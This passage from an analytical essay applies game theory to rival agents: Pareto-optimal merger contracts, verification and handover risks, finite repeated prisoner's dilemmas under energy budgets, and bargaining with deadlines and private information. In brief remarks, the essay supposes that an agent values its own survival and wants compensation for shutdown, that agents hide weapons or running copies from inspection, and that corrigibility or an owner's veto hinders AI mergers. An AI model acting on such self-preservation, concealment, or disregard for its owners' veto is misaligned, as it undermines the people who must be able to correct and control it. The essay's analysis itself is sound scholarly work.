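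The theorem requires shared beliefs. Critch and Russell use an example about a cake to show what goes wrong without them. Alice and Bob have a robot that will either give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

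If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can match that for both of them. Such a robot halves the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range it gives everything to the person with more weight, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between two options, but either Alice or Bob still expects less than 27.

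Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal successor has to keep adjusting the weights. It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability the party assigned to what the successor has since observed. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The ratio is 9 to 1, so Alice gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60 percent sure, the ratio would be 3 to 2 and the robot would still cut the cake in half. The successor must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that party.

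This corrects Dai's original proposal to average the two AIs' beliefs and, separately, their goals. In the cake example, a robot built that way would have fixed weights and could not give both parties 27.

Shifting weights could even allow a deal that overconfidence would otherwise block. For example, A and B might each put their own chance of winning the fight at 0.7. They could build a successor that runs a harmless trial of strength and then serves whichever of them does better. If each is as confident about the trial as about the fight, each expects 70 from the merger. This works only if both accept the trial as a fair substitute for the fight, and if the trial uses up less than the fight would.

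After the trial, one agent has lost nearly everything and would want to withdraw. Critch and Russell's result depends on the parties staying willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. The agents have no choice once a merger is complete, but if it is only half finished, the evidence may arrive while the loser can still fight.

Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. Real rivals are seldom in that position. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, his confidence is evidence, and Alice might accept a lower weight in exchange for the information. Critch lists this kind of trade among the problems still to solve. Another is that the parties may lie about their alternatives to win a higher weight. Suppose fighting would be worth 50 to A and 30 to B, but A claims 60 and B claims 45. The claims add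 up to 105, so a merger that would have benefited both now looks impossible.

### What each agent has to check

To merge, the agents first need goals that someone can read. A program with an explicit scoring rule can share it, but a neural network's goals may be spread through millions of numbers and mixed with everything else it has learned, and a state or a company may have no single goal. It might be possible to isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and have the successor maximise a weighted average of the two outputs. The agents wouldn't have to write their goals down, but they would still have to examine the networks to choose sensible weights. If nobody can separate the goals from everything else, even rational agents can't merge in this way. An agent that values its own survival will also want compensation for shutting down.

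Suppose the goals are readable. In the original LessWrong dispute, the pessimist objected that an agent could send fake source code. Dai's answer to this is strong, because the agents don't need to trust code that is already running. They can assemble the successor from parts that both have inspected and watch each piece go in. Each agent must still understand the finished design well enough to know that it will maximise the agreed sum and contains no hidden flaw. This could be much harder than watching the construction, because the successor may be a very capable system.

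Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share one goal. He thought this would work just as well if group members could verify and enforce the agreement, perhaps with a trusted third party's help. But the process might stop when only two groups were left, since nobody would remain to act as the third party. A and B would have no third party from the start.

Even a perfect check of the successor would not reveal what the agents have kept back. A could hand over 95 percent of its weapons and hide the rest, or leave a copy of itself running somewhere with its old goals. To rule that out, B would have to inspect everything A might own, which is a much bigger job than inspecting one new machine. A fixed environment can help if its rules count every unit of energy and show both agents the total, because neither agent could then hide a reserve.

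The agents must also be free to hand control to a merged successor. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai discusses this problem for *corrigible* AIs, which let people shut them down or change how they work. Such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that answers to its owners in a different way, because the successor couldn't preserve both arrangements. Dai counts this against some approaches to AI safety, since an AI that can't merge may lose out to those that can. In a particular case, an owner's veto can block a merger that both agents want.

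### The handover, and what happens if time runs out

The last step, transferring resources, is the most dangerous. If A transfers its resources first, B can keep its own and attack. Agreeing to transfer at the same time doesn't solve this, because B can break the agreement.

One answer is to give the successor instructions that cover the case where only one agent transfers its resources. The successor serves the agreed combination of goals only if both agents transfer. If only A does, the successor uses A's resources exactly as A would have, and likewise for B. A then loses nothing by going first, since the successor will still fight for it, and B gains nothing by holding back. This requires a successor that is already running when the first transfer arrives and can fight as well as the agent it replaces. The resources must also stay usable during the transfer.

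The agents could also transfer their arms in small slices. Suppose they have agreed on outcomes worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and A has handed over one more slice than B. If this raises B's chance of winning by d, an attack is worth 30 + 100d to B, compared with 40 from carrying on. B will carry on as long as d is below 0.1. The same limit applies to A when B has handed over one more slice. Towards the end, the transfers get safer if the successor is already running, because it holds most of the arms by then and can defend the deal. They get more dangerous if the successor starts only when all the arms have been transferred, because whoever keeps the last working weapon can take everything.

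Each step of a merger uses time or energy, and the consequences of running out depend on how far the agents have got.

| Step | What it uses | If the budget ends there |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on weights | Talk, and computation to compare designs | Both are back where they started, with less |
| Building the successor | Materials, energy and a site both can watch | The same, with an unfinished machine |
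| Checking it | Computation, and access to the other side's holdings | Neither can safely hand anything over |
| Handing over | Transport, and energy to run the successor | One agent may be disarmed while the other isn't |

A merger attempt that fails before the handover uses up resources, but the agents can still fight over what remains. Suppose the talks, building work and checks use 12 of the 100 units. If the merger succeeds, the agents have 88 to share, more than the 80 that would remain if they fought at once. If it fails and they fight over the 88, A can expect 42.8 and B 25.2, a total of 68. On average, the attempt leaves them better off only if it succeeds more than 60 percent of the time. Critch makes a similar point about two countries that might share control of one powerful AI. If bargaining over what it should do is difficult or complicated, they are more likely to give up and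 build competing systems.

Running out during the handover can be much worse for one of them. Suppose A has given most of its arms to a successor that has no energy left to run, and A's chance of winning has dropped from 0.6 to 0.1. A fight would then be worth nothing to A (0.1 × 100 − 10) and 80 to B (0.9 × 100 − 10), twice what B would have got from the merger. If A foresees this, it will go first only if the chance of such an interruption is below one in six. Otherwise it does better by fighting before the handover, for an expected 50.

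That calculation treats the interruption as an accident, but B may be able to cause one by asking for more inspections or delaying its own slice until the energy runs out. A would then have to assume that B will. To prevent this, the agents can set aside enough energy to run the successor before either of them disarms, and have the successor act for whoever has already transferred. If the environment doesn't let them protect that reserve, the merger depends on B's promise to finish, and merging was supposed to make such promises unnecessary.

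## Check what a known end does to cooperation

Agents that can't merge and have no court to enforce their deals may still keep them for the sake of later ones. A shop that cheats a regular customer gains once and then loses that customer's business. This incentive exists only while there is future business to lose, so cooperation also depends on what the agents know about when their dealings will end.

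The usual model is the *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, A and B separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). So both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Unlike the rivals in McBride and Skaperdas's model, neither agent can eliminate the other, so the victim of a defection can retaliate as long as another round follows.

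### How the future can enforce a deal

Suppose the chance of another round is always p. A and B cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both defect permanently. This strategy is called *grim trigger*. An agent that always cooperates expects 3/(1 − p) in total, because 1/(1 − p) is the expected number of rounds, counting the present one. An agent that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

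3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The future doesn't have to be long, because at a continuation probability of 0.5 the agents expect only two rounds, including the current one.

That threshold applies to agents who both cooperate in every round. Taking turns is easier to sustain with these payoffs. For example, A gets 5 and B gets 0 in one round, and they swap in the next. The agent due to get 0 would gain only 1 by defecting, and if it doesn't defect, it can expect a 5 in the next round. This arrangement holds whenever p is at least 0.25, but each agent averages only 2.5 a round.

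### How a known last round undoes it

Now suppose both agents know there will be exactly ten rounds. In round 10, there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded, so both defect. In round 9, each knows that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating again earns no later reward and both defect. The same is true of round 8, and so on back to round 1. This reasoning is called *backward induction*. Each agent ends up with 10 units, instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have given it.

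Harsher threats don't help, because the worst B can do to A in a later round is hold it to 1, which A was going to get anyway. A longer game doesn't help either. The same argument works for a million rounds, and each agent ends up two million units poorer than if both had always cooperated. In every *equilibrium* of the game (a pair of strategies where neither agent could do better by changing its own), both agents defect in every round they actually play.

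However, the argument requires the agents to know a lot about each other. To defect in round 10, A only has to know that the round is the last. To be sure that cooperation is pointless in round 9, A must also know that B knows this and will act on it. For round 8, A must also know what B knows about A, and each earlier round adds another layer. The usual assumption is *common knowledge*, which means that both agents know a fact, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

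### When the clock is an energy supply

An energy budget can limit the number of rounds just as a clock can. Suppose A and B draw on a shared stock of 100 units, each round uses 10, and nothing refills it. If both can see how much is left, they know the game will end after ten rounds, and cooperation unravels.

Random income changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a fixed chance that 10 units arrive, enough for one more round. When only 10 units are left, that chance is the continuation probability. If it is 0.6, cooperation can hold even then, and it is easier to sustain with more units in stock because the next round is certain.

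If the chance of the stock staying at its current level is only 0.2, the agents defect even when the stock is large. With 10 units left, the future is too uncertain to support cooperation, so they defect as they would in a last round. With 20 left, they know they will defect once the stock drops to 10, and the chance of staying at 20 is still only 0.2, so they defect at 20 as well. The same reasoning applies at 30 and at each level up to 100, so cooperation unravels through levels of the stock instead of through rounds.

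| Stock at the start | Chance of income after each round | Expected rounds | Can both cooperate in every round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | no |
| 100 | 0.2 | 12.5 | no |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 | yes |
| 100 | 0.6 | 25 | yes |

The agents in the third row expect the shortest game by far, and they can cooperate. A person judging an environment should therefore ask how likely a refill is when supplies are nearly gone, and not only how large the supplies are. (For chances between 0.25 and 0.5, grim trigger fails at the last 10 units, but taking turns may still work.)

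If the source of income is finite, there may be a round that both agents know to be the last possible one. They would defect if they reached it, and backward induction extends that defection to every earlier round. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9, but the source can't support more than 100 rounds. The chance of reaching round 100 is about 3 in 100,000, yet perfectly exact agents would defect from round 1. Any real supply of energy is finite, so among such agents this would seem to rule out cooperation almost everywhere, which is a reason to ask how exact the agents are.

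### What can stop the unravelling

Backward induction depends on several conditions, one of which is that the single round has only one equilibrium. The economists Benoit and Krishna proved in 1985 that long but finite games can support cooperation if the single round has several equilibria and each agent is better off in some than in others. The agents can then reward or punish each other even at the end.

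For example, suppose the dilemma has a third action, called a siege. If only one agent besieges, it gets 0 and the other loses 3. If both do, each loses 2. Mutual siege is an equilibrium, because an agent that stopped on its own would lose 3 instead of 2. Mutual defection, worth 1 to each, is still an equilibrium. A and B can now agree to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, with a siege for the rest of the game if anyone defects early. From round 9 on, keeping to the agreement is worth 3 + 1 = 4, and defecting is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Each agent gets 28 over the ten rounds, compared with 10 if the siege weren't possible. But after an early defection both would prefer to skip the siege, and if they can talk, they may agree to do so, in which case the threat wouldn't deter early defection.

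Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the other agent can also be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose A is rational, but B thinks A might be a simple machine that plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying B's previous move. If A defects when the machine wouldn't, B learns that A is rational, and both defect from then on. So A does better by imitating the machine while many rounds remain.

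B also has reason to cooperate. Suppose there are 100 rounds and B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is the machine. B can cooperate until A defects and then defect permanently. If A is the machine, B gets 300 instead of the 100 it would get from mutual defection. Otherwise B loses at most 1, in the round when A defects while B is still cooperating. On average B gains more than 19.

For these payoffs, the formula that Kreps and colleagues derive rules out defection while more than 3 + 6/δ rounds remain, where δ is the chance that A is the machine. (This leaves aside equilibria that both agents could improve on.) A 10 percent chance gives 63 rounds and a 1 percent chance gives 603. These figures don't depend on the length of the game, so with a 1 percent chance the agents would cooperate in at least 9,397 rounds out of 10,000. The formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a game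 of ten rounds, but its limit on defection is also very loose. Kreps and colleagues note that for another set of payoffs it allows ten rounds of defection even when the opponent is certain to be the machine, although defection should then occur only in the last round.

Cooperation can occur even if B knows that A is rational, as long as A's rationality is not common knowledge. A may keep imitating the machine because it isn't sure that B knows, and B then plays along because it profits too. But if B only suspects that A might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, and B's own payoffs are common knowledge, both still defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation is possible but not certain.

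Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this idea by varying the chance that people's opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat. Cooperation was highest when the chance was 50 percent, lower when it was 0.1 percent or when people always played other people, and lowest when they changed partners after every round. This fits the theory, though people who knew their opponents were human also cooperated a good deal.

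The agents must also be able to keep track of the end. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, models agents as machines with a limited number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, but cooperating for 199 rounds and then defecting in the 200th takes 200, because the machine has to count. A machine with ten states facing a steady cooperator will defect within the first ten rounds or never. Against grim trigger, defecting that early would lose about 190 rounds of cooperation, so the machine does better if it never defects.

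Neyman published the basic result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, he extended it to machines with enough states to count the rounds, provided that the limit on at least one machine's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. Such machines can begin with a complicated pattern of moves, and remembering it uses up the states they would need for counting. This probably does little to stop most software from defecting, because counting to 200 takes only eight bits and a program with a kilobyte of memory has more than 2 to the power of 8,000 possible states. The result matters more if the environment hides the round number or makes memory scarce.

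Agents may also lack common knowledge of the end even though each knows it almost exactly. *Cooperation in repeated games* (Neyman, 1999) considers players who always know the number of rounds to within a small margin and nearly always know it exactly. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the margin is a single round. The players may also know that they all know the number, and so on for many layers, but not indefinitely. Backward induction needs roughly one more layer for each round it goes back, so it can stop when the layers run out, and the players can cooperate in the earlier rounds.

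Two agents with private energy meters might be in this position. Each can read its own meter but isn't quite sure what the other agent's meter reads, or what the other agent believes about its meter. There must also be no round that both know to be the last possible one, because backward induction could start from that round whatever the meters read. A public countdown removes all this doubt, so announcing the time remaining is worse for cooperation than letting each agent find out for itself.

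The last condition is that agents always choose the best available reply, however little they gain by it. The economist Roy Radner proposed in 1986 that agents might accept a reply that is close to the best. If both play grim trigger for ten rounds, each gets 30. The best reply to grim trigger is to defect only in the last round, which brings the total to 32. The gain averages 0.2 a round, and in a game of 1,000 rounds it would average 0.002. An agent that ignored gains this small would have no reason to start the unravelling. If it kept recalculating the average gain over the remaining rounds, it would still defect near the end, but if it ignored gains below 0.1 a round, it would cooperate until about 20 rounds were left.

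This also resolves the problem of the finite source of random income. Defecting in the hundredth round would gain an agent 2 units, but the chance of reaching that round is 3 in 100,000, so the expected gain is less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. Cooperation fails in this case only if the agents care about gains that small and have common knowledge that they do.

Faster reactions help for a similar reason. An agent that defects first benefits only until the other responds, so if A and B can respond ten times as often, a surprise defection is worth about a tenth as much. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea found that people cooperated far more when they could change their moves continuously than when they played eight separate rounds. The length of a round is part of the environment, and for programs that react in milliseconds, that length could matter more than the number of rounds.

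### What people do when they know the end

People usually cooperate for a while in games where backward induction implies they shouldn't, but for a long time it was unclear whether they learned to stop. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with 212 students at New York University. The students played up to 30 games, each against a randomly chosen partner, and knew how many rounds each game would have.

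Each student played games of either four or eight rounds, with one of two sets of payoffs. Mutual cooperation paid 51 points and mutual defection 39 in both versions. In the "difficult" version, a lone defector got 87 and the victim 5, so defecting was tempting and cooperating was risky. In the "easy" version, the figures were 63 and 22.

Embrey and colleagues also calculated how confident a student had to be that the partner would play grim trigger to prefer it to always defecting, if those were the only two plans. In the ten-round dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two grim-trigger players get 30 each and two constant defectors get 10 each. When a grim-trigger player meets a constant defector, the first gets 9 and the second gets 14. Grim trigger is therefore better if the chance that the partner also plays it is above 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. The table gives this threshold for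 each version of the experiment.

| Payoffs | Rounds | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The middle two rows are the most informative. The eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward reasoning as the four-round game, but the payoffs are such that both games require the same confidence. First-round cooperation was also about the same, with no statistically significant difference. So people seem to cooperate more in longer games because cooperation is worth more there, not because they find it harder to reason back from the end.

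Embrey and colleagues found that two opposing kinds of learning hid the unravelling in the easy eight-round game. Students cooperated more in the first round as they gained experience, and the average round of the first defection stayed at 5.3. At first, many students switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, more of them learned to cooperate up to a chosen round and defect from then on, which reduced early defections. But they also learned to choose an earlier round. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

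That explains why earlier experiments seemed to disagree. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 games of ten rounds, and the average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. The set of players behind these averages changed from game to game, so the fall may be partly an artefact. Andreoni and Miller, however, found that the first defection came later as people played more of their 20 games. Embrey and colleagues think these players were still learning to be consistent.

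Cooperation can unravel very slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated longer play. After 1,000 easy eight-round games, more than 80 percent of the simulated players still cooperated in the first round, though the rate was still falling. In the other three versions of the game, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. When the simulated players from the easy eight-round game faced the difficult payoffs instead, their cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. The difference therefore came mostly from the environment, not from how the students learned.

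One long experiment suggests that the decline can stop. Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Initially, the first defection came earlier and earlier in the games, but cooperation had mostly levelled off by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected first, even when this lost them a good deal.

Hiding the end of a game has mixed effects on cooperation. Pedro Dal Bó compared games of fixed length with games that ended at random but had the same expected length, and people cooperated much more in the first round when the end was random. Lisa Bruttel and her colleagues let players choose not to know how long their game would last. Pairs who didn't know avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle, especially when they didn't know that their partner had also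 chosen not to know. Perhaps this choice makes a player look cooperative only if the partner can see it.

### Agents more rational than people

Better reasoners might cooperate less, because they could count the rounds, would notice small gains and might have fewer doubts about each other. An experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee provides a little evidence for this. It compared individuals with teams of two who could discuss their moves, and found that the teams defected earlier and their cooperation unravelled faster. But the teams tried to defect one round before their opponents without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing, so the experiment isn't a good guide to how perfectly rational agents would behave.

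The comparison of the two games with equal confidence also points the other way. Being able to reason backwards would lead an agent to stop cooperating if people cooperated because they couldn't, but greater intelligence alone wouldn't if they cooperate because their partner may well do the same. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do and found the answers generally accurate. A perfectly rational agent that met those partners should cooperate for several rounds too. Embrey and colleagues estimate that by the end of the experiment, the most profitable plan in the easy eight-round game was to cooperate until round 5 or 6.

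Cooperation therefore depends on how much the agents know about each other. If two rational agents can't inspect each other's code, each may be unsure whether the other is a tit-for-tat machine, and this doubt supports cooperation in a long game. If they publish their code and it shows that both only maximise their own payoffs, the doubt and the cooperation disappear. So the transparency that would make a merger possible can make repeated dealings worse, unless the agents can also use it to commit to cooperating.

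Agents that have learned through trial and selection may behave differently again. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated evolution in this game and found that cooperation could survive for long periods before defectors wiped it out. He also argues that cooperation did so well in Robert Axelrod's better-known simulation because some strategies that would have undermined it were left out. A test on trained agents could mislead in the same way if none of them had learned to defect near the end.

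A more radical reply is that rational agents need not defect even in the last round. Suppose A and B are copies of the same program with the same information. B will decide whatever A decides, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. A should therefore cooperate, and backward induction has no last-round defection to start from. People often call this *superrationality*. It fits the LessWrong optimists' definition of rationality, since these copies would each get 30 over ten rounds, while ordinary rational agents would each get 10.

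The usual objection is that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so whatever B chooses, A gets more by defecting. Defenders of cooperation answer that exact copies share a single decision procedure, so it makes no sense for A to hold B's choice fixed while considering its own. Decision theorists still disagree about this, but for exact copies the defenders seem to be right, because an agent that defects against its copy can predict that it will get 1, when it could have had 3 by cooperating.

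But most agents in conflict aren't copies. Suppose A thinks that B will make the same choice as it does with probability c, whichever choice that is, and takes this into account when deciding. Cooperating in the last round is worth 3c to A, and defecting is worth c + 5(1 − c). Cooperating is better only if c is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. For two agents with different developers, training and positions in the conflict, c might easily be lower. B could also gain by seeming to reason like A and then defecting, so A would need to inspect how B actually decides.

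## Check whether bargaining ends before the deadline

The checks so far covered whether A and B would keep an agreement. A and B also have to reach one before the talks end. Even if something like a court or a long future together would hold them to any division they accept, they still have to choose among the divisions that give A between 50 and 70, and every unit A gains is a unit B loses. The standard theory of bargaining implies that a short deadline shouldn't stop them from agreeing.

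### Bargaining with nothing hidden

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts the other's proposal. Each refusal shrinks what they are dividing, and each agent knows the other's payoffs.

A and B are really bargaining over the surplus of 20, because neither will take less than it expects from fighting. Suppose each refusal uses up a tenth of whatever surplus is left, and let v be the fraction of it that the proposer gets. An agent that refuses becomes the next proposer and gets v of a surplus that is only 0.9 times as large. It will therefore accept 0.9v now, but nothing less. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so

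v = 1 − 0.9v

which gives v = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. If A proposes first, it gets 10.5 of the 20 units and B gets 9.5. The division is 60.5 to 39.5, and B accepts it immediately because refusing wouldn't bring it any more. B could threaten to refuse anything below 45, but A would ignore the threat, since B would do better to accept 39.5 when the time came. In general v is 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the fraction of the surplus that survives a refusal. As refusals get cheaper, the division approaches 60 to 40.

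Unequal losses from delay change the division too. If a refusal leaves A's gains worth 0.9 as much but B's only 0.8, A gets about 14.3 of the 20 units. A fixed loss for each refusal has a more extreme effect. If A loses 1 unit and B loses 2, A proposes to keep the entire surplus and B accepts. If the losses are the other way round, A gets only 1 unit, even though it proposes first. An energy supply may well work like this, with each agent's messages using a fixed amount however much is at stake. The agent whose messages use less energy then takes nearly everything, but the two still agree on the first offer.

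Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, analyzed bargaining with a fixed number of rounds. Whoever proposes in the last round can take all the remaining surplus, because the other agent gets only its disagreement payoff if it refuses. With two rounds, B proposes last and would take the 18 units left by then, so A has to offer B 18 of the original 20 in the first round and keeps 2. With three rounds, A would take the last 16.2, so B would have to offer A 16.2 of the 18 units left in round 2 and would keep 1.8. A therefore offers B 1.8 in the first round and keeps 18.2. The same backward reasoning works for any number of rounds.

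| Rounds allowed | A's share of the 100 units | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 52 | 48 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 56.9 | 43.1 |
| 11 | 63.8 | 36.2 |
| No limit | 60.5 | 39.5 |

Backward induction ruled out cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in bargaining it leads to agreement in the first round, whatever the deadline. The deadline affects only each side's share. Making the last offer is a large advantage when there are few rounds, but that advantage shrinks to very little as the number of rounds grows.

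Bargaining can still take up time if agents have to settle issues one at a time. Fatima and colleagues show that agents who settle ten issues one after another settle the last in round ten. If they discuss all ten as a package, they can settle everything in round one, and each can give way on the issues it cares less about. So a rule against package deals could make a short deadline constrain agents who would otherwise have finished in the first round.

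Without such rules, a deadline alone doesn't explain why rational agents would fail to agree. Something else has to make them refuse an offer or delay making one.

### When one side has something to hide

Private information is one such cause. Suppose A can make only one offer, and the two will fight if B refuses it. Fighting still costs A 10, but B's cost is now 30 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, and only B knows which. Fighting is worth 10 to B if its cost is high (40 − 30) and 30 if its cost is low (40 − 10).

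A has two sensible demands. It can ask for 70, which leaves B 30, and B will accept whatever its cost is. Or it can ask for 90, which leaves B 10. A high-cost B will accept that, but a low-cost B will fight, and fighting is worth 50 to A. On average the bigger demand gives A

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74

This is more than the safe 70, so A asks for 90 and accepts a 40 percent risk of a fight. Neither agent has made a mistake, but each fight destroys 20 units they could have shared, which is an average loss of 8 units per bargain.

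B might try to prevent the fight by telling A that its cost is low. But a high-cost B would say the same to get the better offer, so A learns nothing from it. This is what Fearon meant by private information that agents have reason to misrepresent.

A more destructive fight can make this problem worse. If B's high cost were 20 instead of 30, the bigger demand would be 80 and give A only 68 on average, so A would ask for the safe 70 and there would be no fight. Raising that cost to 30 creates the risk of a fight because A gains more if B accepts the bigger demand. With shifting power, by contrast, a larger surplus always made peace easier to keep. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole found a similar effect in a 1983 model of a buyer and a seller, where widening the range of acceptable prices could make a sale less likely.

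Evidence that B can't fake would solve the problem. If B could open its accounts, A would ask a low-cost B for 70 and a high-cost B for 90, and B would accept either way. A low-cost B would lose nothing by opening them, and if B refused, A could infer that B's cost was high. So whether private information leads to fights depends on whether the environment lets agents prove what they know. Sometimes giving proof harms the agent who gives it, as when showing a secret weapon lets the other side prepare for it.

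### What more rounds can reveal

Letting A make ten offers instead of one leaves the risk of a fight at 40 percent if waiting is free and nobody can attack before the talks end. Suppose A planned to ask for 90 first and come down to 70 if B refused. A high-cost B that expected this would also refuse 90 and wait for the better offer, so A would learn nothing from a refusal. In the last round, A would have the same beliefs as in the single-offer game and would ask for 90 again.

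The deadline makes A's last demand convincing. Suppose every refusal led to another offer. If only a low-cost B refused 90, A would know after a refusal that it could get 70 by asking and only 50 by fighting, so it would ask for 70. A high-cost B would foresee this and refuse 90 too, so A might as well ask for 70 from the start. Removing the deadline could therefore prevent the fight in this example, but only if a low-cost B were willing to wait for the next offer. If it loses anything by waiting, it may prefer to attack immediately, because the best offer it can hope for is worth no more than fighting.

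Talks that last some time can still be useful. In *Optimal Deadlines for Agreements*, Damiano, Li and Suen (2009) studied two players who must choose jointly between two alternatives, each with its own favourite. Sometimes both would prefer the same alternative if they shared what they knew, and sometimes their interests would still conflict. Talking itself lowers the players' payoffs, which gives a player who is unsure of its case a reason to give way. The best deadline allows some time for talks only if the probability of a real conflict is neither too high nor too low. That makes sense because talking is mostly wasted time if a conflict is almost certain, and the players have little to find out if a conflict is very unlikely.

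Even unlimited time doesn't guarantee that a buyer and a seller will make every worthwhile trade. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered cases where each side knows only its own valuation of an object and neither can be certain that a trade would be worthwhile. They proved that if both are free to walk away and nobody outside subsidises them, no bargaining procedure leads them to trade in exactly the cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

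For example, suppose each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the other. One way to remove any reason to lie is to charge the buyer the seller's stated value when they trade, and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither can improve its price by lying, since its own statement affects only whether they trade. But each trader then receives the whole gain from the trade. That gain averages about 16.7, counting pairs that shouldn't trade as zero, so the two traders together receive 33.3 and somebody else has to supply the other 16.7. An entry fee wouldn't cover this, because a buyer who values the object at nearly 0 expects almost no gain and would refuse to pay. Every other procedure that makes all the worthwhile trades has the same shortage.

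Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best result such traders can get without a subsidy. In that case, the traders make a deal only when the buyer's valuation is at least 25 higher than the seller's. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable ones, so they still get 84 percent of the possible gains.

More rounds don't help because the theorem covers procedures of any length. A mediator could replace a thousand rounds of bargaining with one step by asking each agent for its private information, carrying out whatever strategies the two would have used and announcing the result. If no one-step procedure of this kind can result in every worthwhile trade, a procedure with more rounds can't either.

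In the 2004 experiments described in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, James Parco and Amnon Rapoport gave bargainers an outside subsidy, a bonus that theory predicted would make them reveal their true valuations. The bargainers agreed more often, but not nearly as often as predicted, because many kept misstating what the object was worth to them.

A and B risked a fight over B's private costs because the environment let A make a final demand. The theorem doesn't explain this fight, since a different procedure would remove the final demand. For example, A and both kinds of B would do better with a 60 to 40 division than by fighting, so a rule that fixed this division in advance would prevent every fight.

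Private information about strength can be harder to deal with. Suppose only B knows whether it is weak or strong. A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong B. Each side would again lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, so the surplus is 20 in both cases.

| | Fighting is worth to A | Fighting is worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| B is weak | 70 | 10 |
| B is strong | 30 | 50 |

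If A thinks B is weak with probability 0.6, it expects 54 from a fight. A procedure that always ended in peace would have to give a weak B and a strong B the same amount on average, because otherwise the one getting less would imitate the other. A strong B won't accept less than 50, so both types must get at least 50. That leaves A at most 50, so A would rather fight. No procedure can therefore guarantee peace, however many rounds it has, even though both agents know that a fight would destroy 20 units. Only hard evidence of B's strength, or money from outside, could make peace certain.

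This seems to be the best case for the pessimist in the LessWrong thread. It doesn't require a deadline, a broken promise or an irrational agent. But it makes a fight possible, not inevitable, and only if B can't prove its strength.

### Waiting until the last moment

Agents may also delay on purpose. Unions and employers often settle just before a strike is due, and litigants often settle just before trial. In one sample of civil cases, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13 percent on the day itself. Economists call this clustering of agreements before a deadline the *deadline effect*. They have several explanations for it, but waiting causes agents to miss a deal altogether in only some of them.

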